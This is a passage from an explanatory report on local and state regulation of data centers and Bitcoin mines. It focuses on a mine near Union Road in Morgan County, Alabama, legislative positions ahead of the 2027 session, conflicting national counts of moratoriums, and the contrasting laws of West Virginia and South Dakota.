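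A statewide pause also overrides places that want mines. Officials in Russellville have welcomed Synergy South, and a second mining company planned to open there after a TVA study of its power connection. The city's officials could reasonably ask why a dispute in Morgan County should stop a project in Russellville. A pause limited to counties without zoning would protect Union Road without affecting Russellville.

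### The middle course and the 2027 session

With Jones defeated, a statewide pause looks unlikely. In August, Katie Britt, a Republican U.S. senator from Alabama, rejected both a full moratorium and a data center "on every corner". She said communities should weigh the tax revenue against the power demand and have the final say (Knowles, 2026, *Britt stakes out middle ground on Alabama data centers*). But Britt has no vote in the state legislature, and most counties have no legal way to make their decision final, which is also a problem for Tuberville's similar later position.

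State Representative Danny Garrett, who chairs a House budget committee, expects long discussions of data centers in 2027 and a "middle ground" between no restrictions and no projects. He said he did not want Americans' data stored in China, but did not want to infringe on property rights either. The concern about China has little to do with Somerville, because a Bitcoin mine stores no customers' data. Another representative, Ed Oliver, argued in *Alabama didn't become an economic powerhouse by saying no* (2026) that responsible data center development brings investment and jobs.

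None of them has described a rule that VoltCore could use to determine whether it could build. As of early December, no known bill for the 2027 session would give Morgan County zoning or let counties veto data centers.

### Alabama among the states

Local governments across the country have adopted moratoriums so quickly that researchers' counts differ widely. The highest recent count is 632 jurisdictions, from *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), which GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, published on September 10. Six weeks earlier, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, had identified only 54, according to S&P Global. McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local bans or restrictions in 2026.

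The growth in moratoriums cannot explain a gap that large. The researchers probably used different definitions and searched different records, and GatherGov, which sells its tracking, may count most broadly. Even 632 would be less than 2% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. But by early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

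Bitcoin mines started the trend. *Moratorium Nation*, an online dataset, begins with a handful of pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington State in 2018. Several quiet years followed, then a surge in 2026 as AI data centers spread. These totals don't show how many places could enforce their moratoriums, so a moratorium in Morgan County could be counted even if it stopped nothing.

Some states have taken power away from local governments. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that West Virginia's lawmakers barred communities from restricting the noise, lighting or land use of certain data centers and sent the tax revenue to the state. Alabama is less restrictive, because its cities can zone and its counties can seek the power to do so, but so far local rules have not stopped the mine near Union Road.

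South Dakota has moved in the other direction. Its *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, signed on March 24, 2026, bars the state from limiting the authority of counties and cities to regulate or prohibit data centers with a peak demand of ten megawatts or more. The legislature's researchers apparently count cryptocurrency mines as data centers, since they call a 30-megawatt mine the state's largest data center.

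The same sentence would not help Morgan County much, because it protects an authority that South Dakota's counties already have and does not clearly create one. Under Dillon's Rule, an Alabama court would probably want a more explicit grant of authority. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same limitation, since it would only protect land-use authority that a state or local government already holds.

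Another South Dakota proposal addressed a problem closer to Somerville's. Residents of Brandon had no official say when neighboring Sioux Falls rezoned land for a data center near them. Representative John Sjaarda proposed requiring any facility that uses at least 20 megawatts to get a permit from every city or county within a mile that has zoning, News From The States reported. Such a rule could give a town a say over a mine outside its limits, but it would not help Somerville, which has never adopted zoning.

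The lesser-known parts of South Dakota's law would have more effect on Union Road than the famous ones. Electric utilities must charge a data center for all the costs of serving it, including any that remain if it closes or cuts its demand. Before it opens, the operator must tell local water providers how much water it expects to use, and the providers must state in writing whether the supply is sufficient. A similar law would make VoltCore pay for its power connection and disclose its expected water use.
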